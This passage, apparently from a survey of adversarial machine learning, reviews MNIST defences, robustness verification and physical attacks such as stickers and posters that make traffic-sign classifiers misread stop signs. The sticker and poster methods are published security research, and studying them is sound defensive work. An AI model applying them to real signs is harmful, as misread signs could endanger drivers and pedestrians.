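|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0.3 | Always 0 |
| 0.1 | 0 to 0.4 | Always 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.7 | 0 or 1, as the attacker chooses |
| 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.9 | 0 or 1, as the attacker chooses |
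| 0.9 | 0.6 to 1 | Always 1 |
| 1 | 0.7 to 1 | Always 1 |

Rounding each pixel to 0 or 1 removes the perturbation completely from blank background and full ink. The attacker can still change the rounded value of pixels between 0.2 and 0.8, which on MNIST are mostly the smoothed edges of the strokes. Schott and colleagues tested rounding without adversarial training. At ε = 0.3, an ordinary convolutional network had 0% accuracy, and one that rounded its inputs had 64%.

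Mądry and colleagues tried to build the learned features into a network by hand, but PGD fooled the resulting network on every test image. So training must have achieved more than the thresholds. The trained network also relied on unequal biases in its output layer, apparently to make it less likely to predict the digits that are easiest to imitate.

The classifier's protection weakens quickly above the limit used in training. In Schott and colleagues' tests, it classified 88% of the images correctly at that limit, 0.3, but changes of up to 0.34 were enough to make it misclassify half of them.

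A single threshold works poorly on a photograph because it removes the intermediate tones, which make up most of the picture. More thresholds preserve more tones, but each is surrounded by a band of width 2ε in which an attacker can push values across it. Suppose a photograph's values are spread evenly from 0 to 1. At the CIFAR-10 limit of ε = 8/255, keeping eight levels takes seven thresholds, which leaves 7 × 16/255 = 44% of the values within the attacker's reach. Keeping 16 levels leaves 94% within reach. At ε = 0.3, even one threshold leaves 60% within reach.

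The rise from 3.5% to 45.8% on CIFAR-10 shows that the training method carries over to such images, but this particular solution does not. *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) found that digit networks were also harder to fool to begin with, in all three network designs tested.

### Small changes of other kinds

Schott and colleagues agreed that the 0.3 result was real but denied that it solved MNIST. They ran a wide range of attacks on the network and took the most successful one for each image.

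Under L0 the defence was worse than none, because changing four pixels was enough to fool the network on the median image, compared with nine for an ordinary network. An attacker who may set a pixel to any value can push it past any threshold, so a filter that removes faint changes does not help against a few strong ones.

Under L2 the median distance was 1.4, only slightly more than the ordinary network's 1.1. Mądry and colleagues had reported good accuracy even at 4.5, but they had measured it with PGD, and most of the gradient attacks that Schott and colleagues tried also failed. The Boundary Attack, which uses only the network's predicted labels, cut accuracy to 37% at an L2 limit of 1.5, while the next best attack left it at 71%. All the attacks combined cut it to 35%. As in the Defense-GAN results, it is a warning sign when a label-only attack beats attacks that use the gradient. Thresholds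 are a likely cause of the gradient attacks' failure, since a filter whose output is stuck at zero has no gradient.

Thresholds also reduce the L2 change that some attacks need. If a network counts a pixel as ink once it reaches 0.5, an attacker can turn a blank pixel into ink by raising it to 0.5 instead of 1. Switching 12 pixels this way gives an L2 length of √(12 × 0.25) = 1.7, half the 3.5 needed to raise them to 1.

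Schott and colleagues then started from random noise instead of real digits and followed the gradient until the network gave a chosen digit a probability of at least 90%. This worked on both the ordinary and the adversarially trained network, and the resulting images did not look like digits. They show that the adversarially trained network had not learned what a digit looks like, although they are not adversarial examples in the usual sense because they have no original label to preserve.

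(The paper also claims that adversarial training does not do much better than rounding the pixels. By median L∞ distance the two are equal, at 0.34. At the limit of 0.3 adversarial training is well ahead, with 88% against 64%.)

### One generative model for each digit

Their alternative, Analysis by Synthesis (ABS), replaces the usual network with ten small generative models, one trained only on 0s, one only on 1s and so on. Each is a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to produce images from a short list of numbers z. To classify an image x, ABS asks how well each model can reproduce it. For digit c it searches for the z that maximises

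−‖G_c(z) − x‖² / (2σ²) − (a penalty on unusual z),

where G_c(z) is the image that the model for c produces and σ is a constant. The search tries 8,000 random values of z and improves the best with 50 gradient steps. The digit with the highest score wins. If none of the models can reproduce the image, a small constant in the final formula makes the ten probabilities nearly equal, so noise does not receive a confident label.

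Defense-GAN also searched a generator's outputs, but it then passed the result to an ordinary classifier, which an attacker could fool. ABS has no such classifier. Its scores depend on distances, and a perturbation of L2 length ε can change each distance by at most ε. If the model for the correct digit comes within 4 of the image and the best wrong model within 7, the attacker has to close a gap of 3. Ignoring the penalty on z, this takes a perturbation of length at least 1.5. Schott and colleagues used this argument to calculate a lower bound on the perturbation needed to change each image's label. The bound averaged 0.69 on the test set, assuming the search finds the best z.

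Binary ABS, a variant, first rounds each pixel to 0 or 1. The table gives accuracy under the best attack found for each image.

| Classifier | Clean | L2 limit 1.5 | L∞ limit 0.3 | L0 limit 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional network | 99.1% | 8% | 0% | 19% |
| The same with rounded pixels | 98.5% | 3% | 64% | 38% |
| Nearest neighbour | 96.9% | 53% | 22% | 34% |
| Mądry and colleagues' network | 98.8% | 35% | 88% | 0% |
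| ABS | 99.0% | 80% | 8% | 78% |
| Binary ABS | 99.0% | 39% | 77% | 82% |

Neither version of ABS is best under all three distance measures. ABS does well under L2 and L0 but has only 8% accuracy under L∞, where a change of 0.3 to every pixel can reach an L2 length of 8.4. Binary ABS fixes this weakness by rounding pixel values, but loses most of the L2 advantage. Its L∞ ranking against the adversarially trained network depends on the limit chosen. Binary ABS trails at 0.3 but would lead at 0.35, since its median L∞ distance is 0.44.

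In the paper's pictures, successful perturbations against ABS often make the digit look halfway between the original and another digit, while those against Mądry and colleagues' network are visible but look like meaningless smudges.

The scores may overstate the robustness of ABS, because a stronger attack could still exist. Schott and colleagues acknowledge that its search makes an exact gradient unavailable, so they estimated gradients numerically, used attacks that need only labels, and designed an attack for ABS that moves the image towards one generated by the best-fitting model of a wrong digit. ABS was also slow, and a first attempt on CIFAR-10 reached only 54% clean accuracy. Two later groups of experiments tested both versions with perturbations that change the digit itself and with ordinary image damage.

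### Perturbations that change the digit

Robust accuracy is meaningful only if every image within the limit on the size of changes still shows the original digit. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues tried to break that assumption by changing the digit that people see without changing the classifier's answer.

Rounding each pixel to 0 or 1 gives the clearest example. If an attacker adds the extra strokes of a 4 to a 1 in grey, with pixel values just below 0.5, a person sees a 4. Rounding removes the new strokes, so the classifier receives exactly the same 1 as before.

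Their general attack uses no classifier. It rotates, shifts, stretches and slants the training images that have other labels, then finds the one closest to the test image. For L0, it finds the groups of pixels that differ between the two images, tries adding different combinations of them to the test image, and uses a generative network to pick a convincing result. For L∞, it moves every pixel by up to 0.3 towards its value in the other image. Successful L0 examples changed about 26 pixels on average.

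Forty people labelled the attacked images, mixed with ordinary digits. Their most common answer differed from the original digit in 55 of 100 cases for the L0 attack and 21 for the L∞ attack. If at least 70% of viewers have to agree on the new digit, the counts fall to 48 and 14.

On the successful examples, robust classifiers agreed with people at most 58% of the time for L0 and 5% for L∞. Jacobsen and colleagues concluded that training against small perturbations makes classifiers more vulnerable to this opposite kind of error. Their comparison only partly supports this conclusion, because their undefended network agreed with people on 54% of the L0 examples, slightly less often than ABS (58%), and on none of the L∞ examples.

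The same five researchers studied the question again in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues), using a different undefended network, a ResNet-18. The table shows how often each classifier agreed with people on the successful examples.

| Classifier | L0 | L∞, 0.3 | L∞, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-18 | 80% | 33% | 51% |
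| Mądry and colleagues' L∞ training | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| ABS | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| Binary ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |

Now the undefended network is clearly ahead. The change from 54% to 80% under L0 suggests that the size of the gap depends heavily on the choice of ordinary network. With only 21 successful examples at 0.3, each one also changes the result by almost five percentage points. A series of networks that the team trained against PGD at increasing limits, up to 0.4, provides more convincing evidence. The larger the training limit, the less often the networks agreed with people on the altered digits.

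The L∞ attack was crude, so one of the researchers also edited 50 test images by hand, using a program that enforced the limit. With a limit of 0.3, the hand edits changed the digit in 26% of cases, only slightly more than the automatic attack did. With a limit of 0.4, they changed it in 88% of cases, compared with 37% for the automatic attack.

This matters most for classifiers with mathematical proofs of robustness. One such network was proven to be at least 87% accurate on the MNIST test set at ε = 0.4. On the 100 automatic examples at that limit, it gave the original label 96 times, as expected from the proof, but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the handmade examples, it agreed with people 12% of the time. A classifier that always gave the original label would score almost exactly the same, because people still saw the original digit in about 63% of the automatic examples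 and 12% of the handmade ones. The proof is correct, but the label it guarantees is wrong whenever the alteration has changed the digit people see.

### The trade-off argument

Tramèr and colleagues argue that no choice of ε avoids the problem when distance in pixels does not match what people see. One of their examples turns a 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels, while many larger changes, such as adding scattered dots, leave it a readable 3. A classifier that keeps the label "3" for every change of up to 25 pixels gets the 5 wrong. With a limit of 15 pixels, it may still misread the dotted 3. Raising the limit therefore reduces errors of the second kind but increases errors of the first.

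A better measure of distance would solve this, but they show that finding one is as hard as the original task. If a measure always put images of the same digit closer together than images of different digits, giving each new image the label of its nearest labelled neighbour would classify every image correctly.

A network can be robust to perturbations large enough to change the digit and still score well on the test set. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this surprising result to the way MNIST was made. The digits are centred, cleaned and nearly black and white, so the test set lacks ambiguous images between two classes, and a classifier can ignore such images without losing accuracy. Some crude features also predict the label better than they should. For instance, the number of pixels above 0.5 should be a poor predictor of whether a digit is an 8, but in MNIST it predicts 8s fairly well,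 and it barely changes under a perturbation of 0.4.

They make the point precise with an invented two-class task. The true class is the sign of a feature x₁, which is always +½ or −½. Another feature, x₂, is +1 or −1 and is almost unrelated to the class in general, but careful cleaning of the dataset has made the two agree nearly always. A classifier that uses only x₂ scores almost perfectly and withstands a change of 0.99 to every feature. But a change of more than ½ to x₁ can reverse its sign, and therefore the true class.

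If this diagnosis is right, more varied training data should help. The team trained networks against an attacker who also rotated and shifted the digits. These networks agreed with people more often, but the ones trained with large limits still agreed with people less often than an undefended network did.

The argument also applies to photographs, although the usual limits on perturbation size are much smaller there. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which CIFAR-10 perturbations of 25/255 reliably misled people and perturbations of 32/255 could blend one class into another. Some defences already aimed to resist perturbations of 32/255, four times the limit in the table of Mądry and colleagues' results.

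### Ordinary damage to the image

Thresholds also have a more mundane drawback. Mu and Gilmer (2019), in *MNIST-C*, applied 15 kinds of damage to the MNIST test set, including noise, blur, fog, rotation, added lines and splatters. No attacker chooses the damage to suit the classifier. Mu and Gilmer set each kind at a level that lowered the accuracy of an ordinary convolutional network but, by their own inspection, left the digits readable.

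The ordinary network averaged 91.21%. Three adversarially trained networks averaged between 78.86% and 81.14%, and ABS 82.46%. (The averages count the undamaged test set as a sixteenth condition. Without it, the ordinary network has 90.7%, the adversarially trained ones about 78% to 80%, and ABS 81.4%.) The breakdown is more informative:

| Damage | Ordinary network | Trained against PGD, after Mądry and colleagues | ABS |
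|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 97.32% | 44.64% | 98.08% |
| Impulse noise (random black and white dots) | 95.20% | 57.47% | 97.10% |
| Stripe with inverted pixels | 91.47% | 62.54% | 24.39% |
| Fog | 91.68% | 65.21% | 52.14% |
| Zigzag lines | 91.79% | 70.09% | 96.19% |
| Glass blur | 94.01% | 93.93% | 90.63% |
| Edges only | 67.17% | 79.76% | 62.81% |

The first five rows account for over nine tenths of the gap between the ordinary network and the one trained against PGD. They are also the kinds of damage where relying on thresholds should hurt accuracy. Brightening the image or covering it with fog can lift the blank background over a threshold, so that it counts as ink. Another of the adversarially trained networks had 10.36% accuracy on brightened digits, about the same as guessing. Impulse noise switches single pixels fully on or off, much as an L0 attack does, and Schott and colleagues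 had already found a weakness to such attacks. The ordinary and PGD-trained networks were about equal on several other kinds of damage, and the PGD-trained one was better on images reduced to their edges.

Mu and Gilmer draw the same connection to thresholds. They also note that adversarial training makes CIFAR-10 networks much better at handling corrupted images, so the harm seems to come from the solution that MNIST permits rather than from adversarial training in general. However, the networks compared had different designs, so some of the gap may not come from training.

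### The case for norm limits

None of these critics wanted to abandon limits on perturbation size. Jacobsen and colleagues call resistance to norm-limited perturbations a useful benchmark task but object to treating it as robustness in general. Mądry and colleagues had themselves described it as a stepping stone and left better measures of visual similarity to future work.

The label-changing experiments also show roughly how far the benchmark can be trusted on digits. At ε = 0.4 it is close to meaningless, because a patient person with an image editor can change most digits. At 0.3 about a quarter are at risk, so a score of 88% overstates how often the network would be right about what the image shows. Label changes are much less of a concern at far smaller values of ε. In Schott and colleagues' tests, the median image needed an L∞ change of only 0.08 to fool the ordinary network, and misreading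 a digit after so faint a change is clearly a mistake.

Some of the trade-off remains even at small limits. Tramèr and colleagues found that networks trained to withstand changes below 0.1 were more likely than undefended ones to miss a real change of digit. Researchers can measure this kind of error too, but people have to look at the images, so testing for it is much slower and more expensive than testing robust accuracy.

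## Exact answers on small networks, 2017 to 2026

The best attack in the MNIST challenge left Mądry and colleagues' network with 88.00% accuracy, but a better attack could still lower that figure, because a failed attack doesn't prove that no adversarial example exists. Proving that requires ruling out every perturbation within the limit, and there are far too many to try one by one. Programs called verifiers rule them out by analyzing the network's equations. The early verifiers could handle only small networks, which made MNIST a natural place to use them.

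Attacks and proofs can both bound the smallest perturbation that changes a network's label for an image. If an attack on a digit succeeds with an L∞ perturbation of 0.08, and a verifier proves that no perturbation of up to 0.05 changes the label, the smallest one that does is between 0.05 and 0.08. Better attacks and proofs may narrow this range until the two bounds meet at the exact value. Over a whole test set, an attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy and a proof gives a lower bound.

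### Splitting a ReLU into cases

Take an invented classifier that reads a single pixel x, computes

h = ReLU(x − 0.6),

and predicts "3" as long as the score 1 − 4h is positive. The original pixel is 0.5.

At ε = 0.1, x stays between 0.4 and 0.6. The ReLU's input is never positive, so h is always 0 and the score is always 1, which already proves that the label cannot change. At ε = 0.3, x can be anything from 0.2 to 0.8, and the ReLU may be off or on. The verifier therefore splits the problem:

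- If x is at most 0.6, h is 0 and the score is 1.
- If x is between 0.6 and 0.8, h is x − 0.6 and the score is 1 − 4(x − 0.6), which falls no lower than 0.2.

The score is positive in both cases, so there is no adversarial example at ε = 0.3. At ε = 0.4, the second case extends to x = 0.9, where the score is −0.2. The verifier returns that pixel value as a counterexample. The score reaches zero at x = 0.85, so the exact boundary is a perturbation of 0.35.

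Once each ReLU is fixed as on or off, the network is linear, and finding the worst input to a linear function is easy even with 784 pixels. But n undecided ReLUs can be on or off in up to 2ⁿ combinations, and each combination is a separate case. The general problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case.

### How close attacks come to the minimum

The Carlini and Wagner attack searches for the smallest perturbation, but the true minimum may be smaller by an unknown amount. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) measured this gap using Reluplex, a verifier for ReLU networks, on a network with three layers of 24 units and 97% accuracy on MNIST.

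They picked 10 test images and aimed each at the nine wrong digits, which made 90 cases. Each search began with the adversarial example the attack had found. Reluplex then determined whether one existed within a smaller distance, and the researchers narrowed the range until it was less than 0.001 wide. They repeated the experiment on a copy of the network trained with Mądry and colleagues' method. Many of the searches ran out of time, and the table covers only those that finished.

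| Network | Cases finished | Average L∞ distance, attack | Average L∞ distance, true minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| Adversarially trained | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 |

For both networks, the true minimum distance to an adversarial example was on average about 12% smaller than the distance the attack found. In many cases it was 30% or 40% smaller, because the attack had followed the gradient to a local minimum. Adding random steps before the gradient search helped little.

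In the 35 cases that finished on both networks, adversarial training raised the average distance to the nearest adversarial example from 0.039 to 0.165. The paper calls this a 423% improvement, but that is the ratio, and the increase is 323%. Defensive distillation, by contrast, had mostly made adversarial examples harder to find rather than moving them further away. In 7 of the 35 cases, adversarial training reduced the distance, by 12.8% on average.

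The factor of 4.2 is probably somewhat high for the full set, because Reluplex tended to finish on the cases where the ordinary network was easiest to fool. The attack's average distance was 0.042 in the finished cases and 0.063 over all 90. The closest examples found for all 90 cases average 0.061 for the ordinary network and 0.203 for the adversarially trained one, a factor of 3.3, although some of those distances are not proven minima. Ten images are also a small sample, and when the attack did poorly for one target digit, it often did poorly for the same image's other targets.

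Carlini and colleagues suggest testing other defences the same way, on a network small enough to verify. They expect a defence that fails on large images to fail on small ones too, but rounding pixels to black or white is a counterexample, because it works on digits and not on photographs. An exact test on digits can still expose a defence that only stops current attacks.

### Training a network so that proofs succeed

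Splitting cases is too slow to repeat throughout training. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, used a looser calculation that is much faster. In the one-pixel example at ε = 0.3, the ReLU's input z = x − 0.6 runs from −0.4 to 0.2. Their method replaces the exact ReLU with three conditions on its output:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ (z + 0.4)/3.

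The third condition is that the output cannot lie above the straight line between the ReLU's values at the two ends of the range. Together the conditions describe a triangle that contains every true output and some impossible ones. At z = 0, for instance, the triangle allows anything up to 0.13, although the real unit outputs 0. If the label cannot change even with these extra outputs, it cannot change in the real network. The result is inconclusive if the label can change when they are allowed.

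Because all three conditions are linear, Wong and Kolter could bound the worst case with a single backward pass through a slightly modified network, though they needed further passes to find the range of each ReLU's input. They then trained the network to optimize this bound. The table gives their results on MNIST at an L∞ limit of 0.1.

| Training | Clean error | Error under PGD | Proven upper limit on error |
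|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.07% | 81.68% | 100% |
| Certified | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |

No attack within the limit, known or not yet invented, can push the certified network's error on this test set above 5.82%. Training for this guarantee lowered accuracy on clean images somewhat and took about five hours on one graphics processor, between 100 and 1,000 times the usual amount of computing. The bound is useless for the ordinary network, because this calculation gives tight results mainly on networks trained for it. The guarantee was also much weaker on photographs of house numbers, where the proven limit on error was about 41% at an ε of only 0.01.

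### The exact error of a digit classifier

PGD had shown that the certified network's true error was at least 4.11%, and a proof had shown that it was at most 5.82%. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, found that it was 4.38%. They list the clean error as 1.89%, so they may have tested a slightly different copy of the network. By these figures, PGD had missed adversarial examples for 27 of the 10,000 test images, and the looser proof had failed on 144 images that have none.

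Their method gives each undecided ReLU a variable a, which must be 0 (off) or 1 (on). If the ReLU's input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the constraints are

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a and h ≤ z − l(1 − a).

Setting a to 0 forces h to be 0, and setting it to 1 forces h to equal z. A standard solver then searches for values that produce a wrong label. If a could also be a fraction between 0 and 1, the constraints would give the same triangle Wong and Kolter used.

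The network had 4,804 ReLUs, but within the limit an average of 1,553 were always on and 3,130 always off, leaving 121 undecided. Calculating bounds also ruled out between six and seven of the nine wrong digits before the search began. Although 121 ReLUs allow about 10³⁶ combinations, the solver explored fewer than two branches per image on average. Each image took 3.52 seconds, so the whole test set took about ten hours on eight processors.

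Tjeng and colleagues did the same for networks of this design that were given certified training at larger perturbation limits. The exact figure shows how many adversarial examples PGD failed to find.

| L∞ limit | Clean error | Error under PGD | Exact error | Earlier proven limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 5.82% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 17.50% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 35.03% |
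| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 62.49% |

PGD's estimate was close to the exact value at a limit of 0.1, but almost ten percentage points off at 0.4. Robust accuracy measured with PGD alone may therefore be noticeably too high at large limits.

Certified training also makes a network easier to check. A network of the same design trained against PGD had 546 undecided ReLUs and took an average of 136 seconds per image. The solver timed out on some images after 20 minutes, so Tjeng and colleagues could only narrow the network's error at ε = 0.1 to between 4.21% and 7.21%. A network can be more robust than anyone is able to prove. At ε = 0.3, the certified network in the table has a proven, exact robust accuracy of 74.21%. Mądry and colleagues' network has kept 88.00% accuracy under the attacks tried so far, but that figure is unproven.

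The method also worked on larger networks, including one with 107,496 ReLUs for CIFAR-10 photographs. That network's error at ε = 8/255 was between 77.29% and 77.60%. The range is narrow, but the network was a poor classifier that got 72.93% of the clean images wrong.

### Traffic signs in the verification competition

Since 2020 an annual competition has compared verifiers on shared problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest edition. The organisers run every tool on hardware of equal cost, award 10 points for each correct proof or valid counterexample, and deduct 150 for each wrong answer.

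One set of problems uses GTSRB. Mădălina Eraşcu and Andreea Postovan of the West University of Timișoara contributed three binarised networks, in which most numbers are limited to −1 and +1 so that the networks can run on hardware with little memory and power.

| Image size | Clean accuracy on GTSRB | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 64×64 | 96.45% | 1.78 million |
| 48×48 | 95.28% | 0.91 million |
| 30×30 | 81.54% | 1.01 million |

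They tested each network on three random test images at five L∞ limits (1, 3, 5, 10 and 15), for a total of 45 cases, and allowed up to 480 seconds for each case. The limits make sense only on the 0-to-255 scale, where they are about 0.004 to 0.059 of the full range. Binarised units are difficult for gradient attacks because their output jumps from −1 to +1 and is flat on either side, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

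*The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) reports that α,β-CROWN settled each of the last 14 traffic-sign cases in about 8.5 seconds, while the three other tools listed settled none. All 14 answers were counterexamples showing that the networks could be fooled, so none was a proof of robustness.

In 2026 α,β-CROWN won again. It combines bounds similar to Wong and Kolter's with case splitting, and it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the regular track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. The 45 traffic sign cases make up little more than 1% of that track, so the total is a poor guide to how well verifiers do on signs.

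Verifiers can have bugs. The 2026 results list 955 wrong answers or missing counterexamples for one early-stage tool, 94 for the fourth-place tool and one for the winner. The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they can check a claim that none exists only if another tool finds one or they built the problem with a known answer. They eventually want tools to supply proofs that another program can check.

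Many verifiers treat arithmetic as exact, but a computer rounds numbers as it runs the network, which can change the label of an input close to a decision boundary. In 2026 the organisers accepted counterexamples whose outputs missed the required condition by up to 0.0001, but did not use them to mark another tool's proof as wrong.

Results on photographs have improved since Tjeng and colleagues' experiments. One of the CIFAR-10 networks in the 2026 competition has 57.19% clean accuracy and a proven robust accuracy of 35.49% at ε = 8/255, compared with about 27% and 22% for the earlier network. These accuracies are still far below those that certified training achieved on digits in 2017.

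### What a proof covers

A proof covers one network with fixed weights, particular images, and one norm and size limit. If the developer retrains the network, the verifier has to start again. The sign benchmark uses nine images from a test set of 12,630, too few to estimate any network's robust accuracy.

Wong and Kolter's calculation can also run on a new image whose correct label is unknown. If it shows that no perturbation within the limit changes the predicted label, the image cannot be an adversarial version, within that limit, of an image the network classifies correctly. The check therefore catches every such attack, but it also flags some ordinary images.

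Nor does a proof guarantee that the original label is still right after the change, as the hand-edited digits showed.

Stickers and changes in lighting can easily fall outside the limits in the sign benchmark. A white sticker on a dark part of a sign can change pixels by 200 levels or more, but the benchmark's largest limit is 15. Wong and Kolter point out that norm limits also leave out attacks such as specially made glasses that fool face recognition, and rotations and shifts of the image.

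Verifiers can handle some of these changes if someone first describes them mathematically. Ladner and colleagues list one benchmark in which a generative model produces slanted MNIST digits and another that covers camera movement in indoor scenes. Their example of a camera movement is 0.00001 metres, a hundredth of a millimetre.

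## Stickers, posters and shadows on traffic signs, 2017 to 2022

In the attacks described so far, the attacker changes the pixel values in an image file just before the classifier reads it. Someone who wants a passing car to misread a sign usually cannot access that file and must alter the sign itself, which is called a physical attack. A camera then photographs the sign from positions the attacker does not control.

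### Why a perturbation can fail on a real sign

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) lists the obstacles to attacking a physical sign. As a car approaches, the distance and angle change, so the same pattern falls on different pixels in every frame. Light and weather change the colours. A printer cannot produce every colour and gets others slightly wrong, and a camera may not register very faint changes. The attacker also cannot alter the background, which ordinary attacks change as freely as the sign itself.

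Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio found in 2016 that some adversarial examples still work after being printed and photographed with a phone. But Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues point out in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) that the camera was almost directly in front of the printout.

In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) altered each of 100 stop sign photographs with three standard attacks, printed the results on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. They then ran YOLO, a detector, on the photographs of the prints. A detector searches a scene for objects, draws a box around each one and labels it, whereas a classifier only labels the image it receives.

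| Printed stop signs | Detected at 0.5 m | Detected at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| FGSM | 57% | 29% |
| FGSM in 20 small steps | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS | 34% | 33% |

Two of the attacks roughly halved detection at 0.5 metres, and none had any visible effect at 1.5 metres. But YOLO missed 72% of the unaltered signs at 1.5 metres, so there were few detections for an attack to prevent. The effect of distance also depended on the pattern. Lu and colleagues made a second batch of patterns from 30 photographs to fool a classifier trained on GTSRB with American stop signs added. With these coarser patterns, FGSM cut YOLO's detection rate from 67% to 47% at 0.5 metres and from 30% to 7% at 1.5 metres.

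Lu and colleagues also fixed large prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. The detector rarely misread the altered signs. In the one case they describe, it labelled a sign as a sports ball in two frames and correctly in the rest. They concluded that a majority vote over the frames would protect a car. But they had not designed any of their attacks to survive a change of view, and they asked whether anyone could build one that would.

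### Expectation over transformation

Athalye and colleagues could. Their method, expectation over transformation, optimises one perturbation over many simulated views at once. Let x be the original image, x′ the altered one, t the target class and r a random change of view, such as a rotation combined with a change in brightness. The attacker looks for the x′ that maximises

the average over r of [log P(t | r(x′)) − λ·d(r(x′), r(x))],

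where P is the probability that the classifier gives to the target, d measures how different the two images look after the same change of view, and λ sets how much that difference counts. At each step the attacker draws new random views, computes the gradient for each and follows the average.

Suppose a camera photographs a sign from the front and from either side. Perturbation A gives the target class a probability of 0.99 from the front and 0.01 from each side, while perturbation B gives it 0.7 from all three positions. An attack optimized only for the front view would select A. Expectation over transformation would select B because it maximizes the average logarithm of the probability across all three views, which is −0.36 for B and −3.07 for A.

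Athalye and colleagues tested the method on a classifier for ImageNet photographs. They altered 1,000 images and viewed each under 1,000 random combinations of rotation, scaling, shifting, lighting and noise. On average, the classifier assigned the attacker's chosen class to 96.4% of the views. They also 3D-printed a turtle with an adversarial colour pattern and photographed it from 100 positions. The classifier classified it as a rifle in 82 photographs, as another wrong class in 16 and as a turtle in two. It classified a 3D-printed baseball as espresso, the attacker's target, in 59 of 100 photographs.

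Covering a wider range of views generally requires a larger perturbation, which makes the change more visible. The attack is also not guaranteed to work from views outside that range.

*DARTS*, by Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues, measures the benefit of averaging a targeted attack over random changes in perspective, brightness and size. The team attacked 1,000 random GTSRB test images with this method and with an ordinary targeted attack. The two attacks' perturbations were almost equally large on average.

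| Attack | Success in the image file | Success after random changes of view |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.91% | 46.74% |
| Averaged over views | 99.07% | 95.50% |

Changing the view makes about half of the ordinary attack's successful examples fail, but very few of the second attack's. The test favours the second attack because it used the same kinds of change as that attack's optimisation. All of the work was done on a computer.

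### Robust physical perturbations

Eykholt and colleagues' method, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), also averages over views, but many of its views are real photographs of the sign at different distances and angles and in different light. Simulated changes, they argued, can miss subtle physical effects. They added random cropping, brightness changes and distortions to the photographs and searched for the δ that minimises

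λ·‖M·δ‖ + N(δ) + the average over photographs xᵢ of J(xᵢ + Aᵢ(M·δ), t).

M is a mask, a grid with ones where the attacker may change the sign and zeros everywhere else, so the background stays unchanged. Aᵢ moves the perturbation to match the sign's position in photograph i. If the sign is tilted, the perturbation tilts too. J is the classifier's loss for the target label t.

N is a penalty for colours that a printer cannot reproduce. Each colour in the perturbation contributes the product of its distances to all the printable colours, and N is the sum of these products. A colour that is exactly printable adds nothing, because one of its distances is zero.

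To decide where to put the stickers, Eykholt and colleagues first let the attack change the whole sign, with a penalty that favours a few large changes over many small ones. They then ran the attack again, using a mask to restrict it to the areas where the changes had gathered. They could also shape the mask like graffiti, which people are used to seeing on signs. They printed the result, cut it out and stuck it on the sign.

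The team attacked two classifiers with full knowledge of the weights. One used the 17 most common sign types in the American LISA set and had 91% clean accuracy. The other used GTSRB and had 95.7%, but the team had no German stop sign to put stickers on, so they had replaced every stop sign in its training, validation and test images with American ones from LISA. The results reported for GTSRB therefore concern the only class whose images came from another dataset. A network trained this way might recognise stop signs partly by the look of images from LISA's cameras, but it correctly labelled 99.4% of the team's own 181 stop sign photographs, so it can't have relied on that alone.

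For the stationary tests, the researchers photographed each altered sign from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet (1.5 to 12 metres) away and up to 60 degrees to the side. A photograph counted only if the classifier read the unaltered sign correctly from the same position. Each row of the table gives the results for a single sign.

| Classifier | Altered sign | Target | Read as the target |
|---|---|---|---|
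| LISA | Stop sign covered by a poster | Speed limit 45 | 15 of 15 |
| LISA | Right-turn poster with a faded arrow | Stop | 11 of 15 |
| LISA | Stop sign with graffiti-like lettering | Speed limit 45 | 10 of 15 |
| LISA | Stop sign with black and white stickers | Speed limit 45 | 15 of 15 |
| GTSRB | Stop sign with black and white stickers | Speed limit 80 | 12 of 15 |

The lettering missed its target five times, always from 10 feet or closer. Lu and colleagues had expected a car to read the sign correctly while it was still distant, but here the sign became easier to read as the camera came nearer.

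In the drive-by tests, a phone camera on a car filmed the sign from about 250 feet (76 metres) at up to 20 miles per hour, and the team classified every tenth frame. The LISA classifier classified the poster as the target in 100% of these frames and the black and white stickers in 84.8%. For the GTSRB classifier, the rate was 87.5%. The paper gives no frame counts, and the last two percentages could come from as few as 33 and 8 frames. Frames from one drive past one sign also resemble each other, so even a large number of them would be weak evidence about other signs or roads.

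Eykholt and colleagues cropped every image by hand to match the photographs they had used to make the perturbation. When they cropped the black and white sticker images at random, keeping most of the sign in view, the success rate fell from 100% to 70% on LISA and from 80% to 60% on GTSRB. The classifiers still gave some wrong label in 90% of cases on LISA and in all cases on GTSRB.

### Classifiers against detectors

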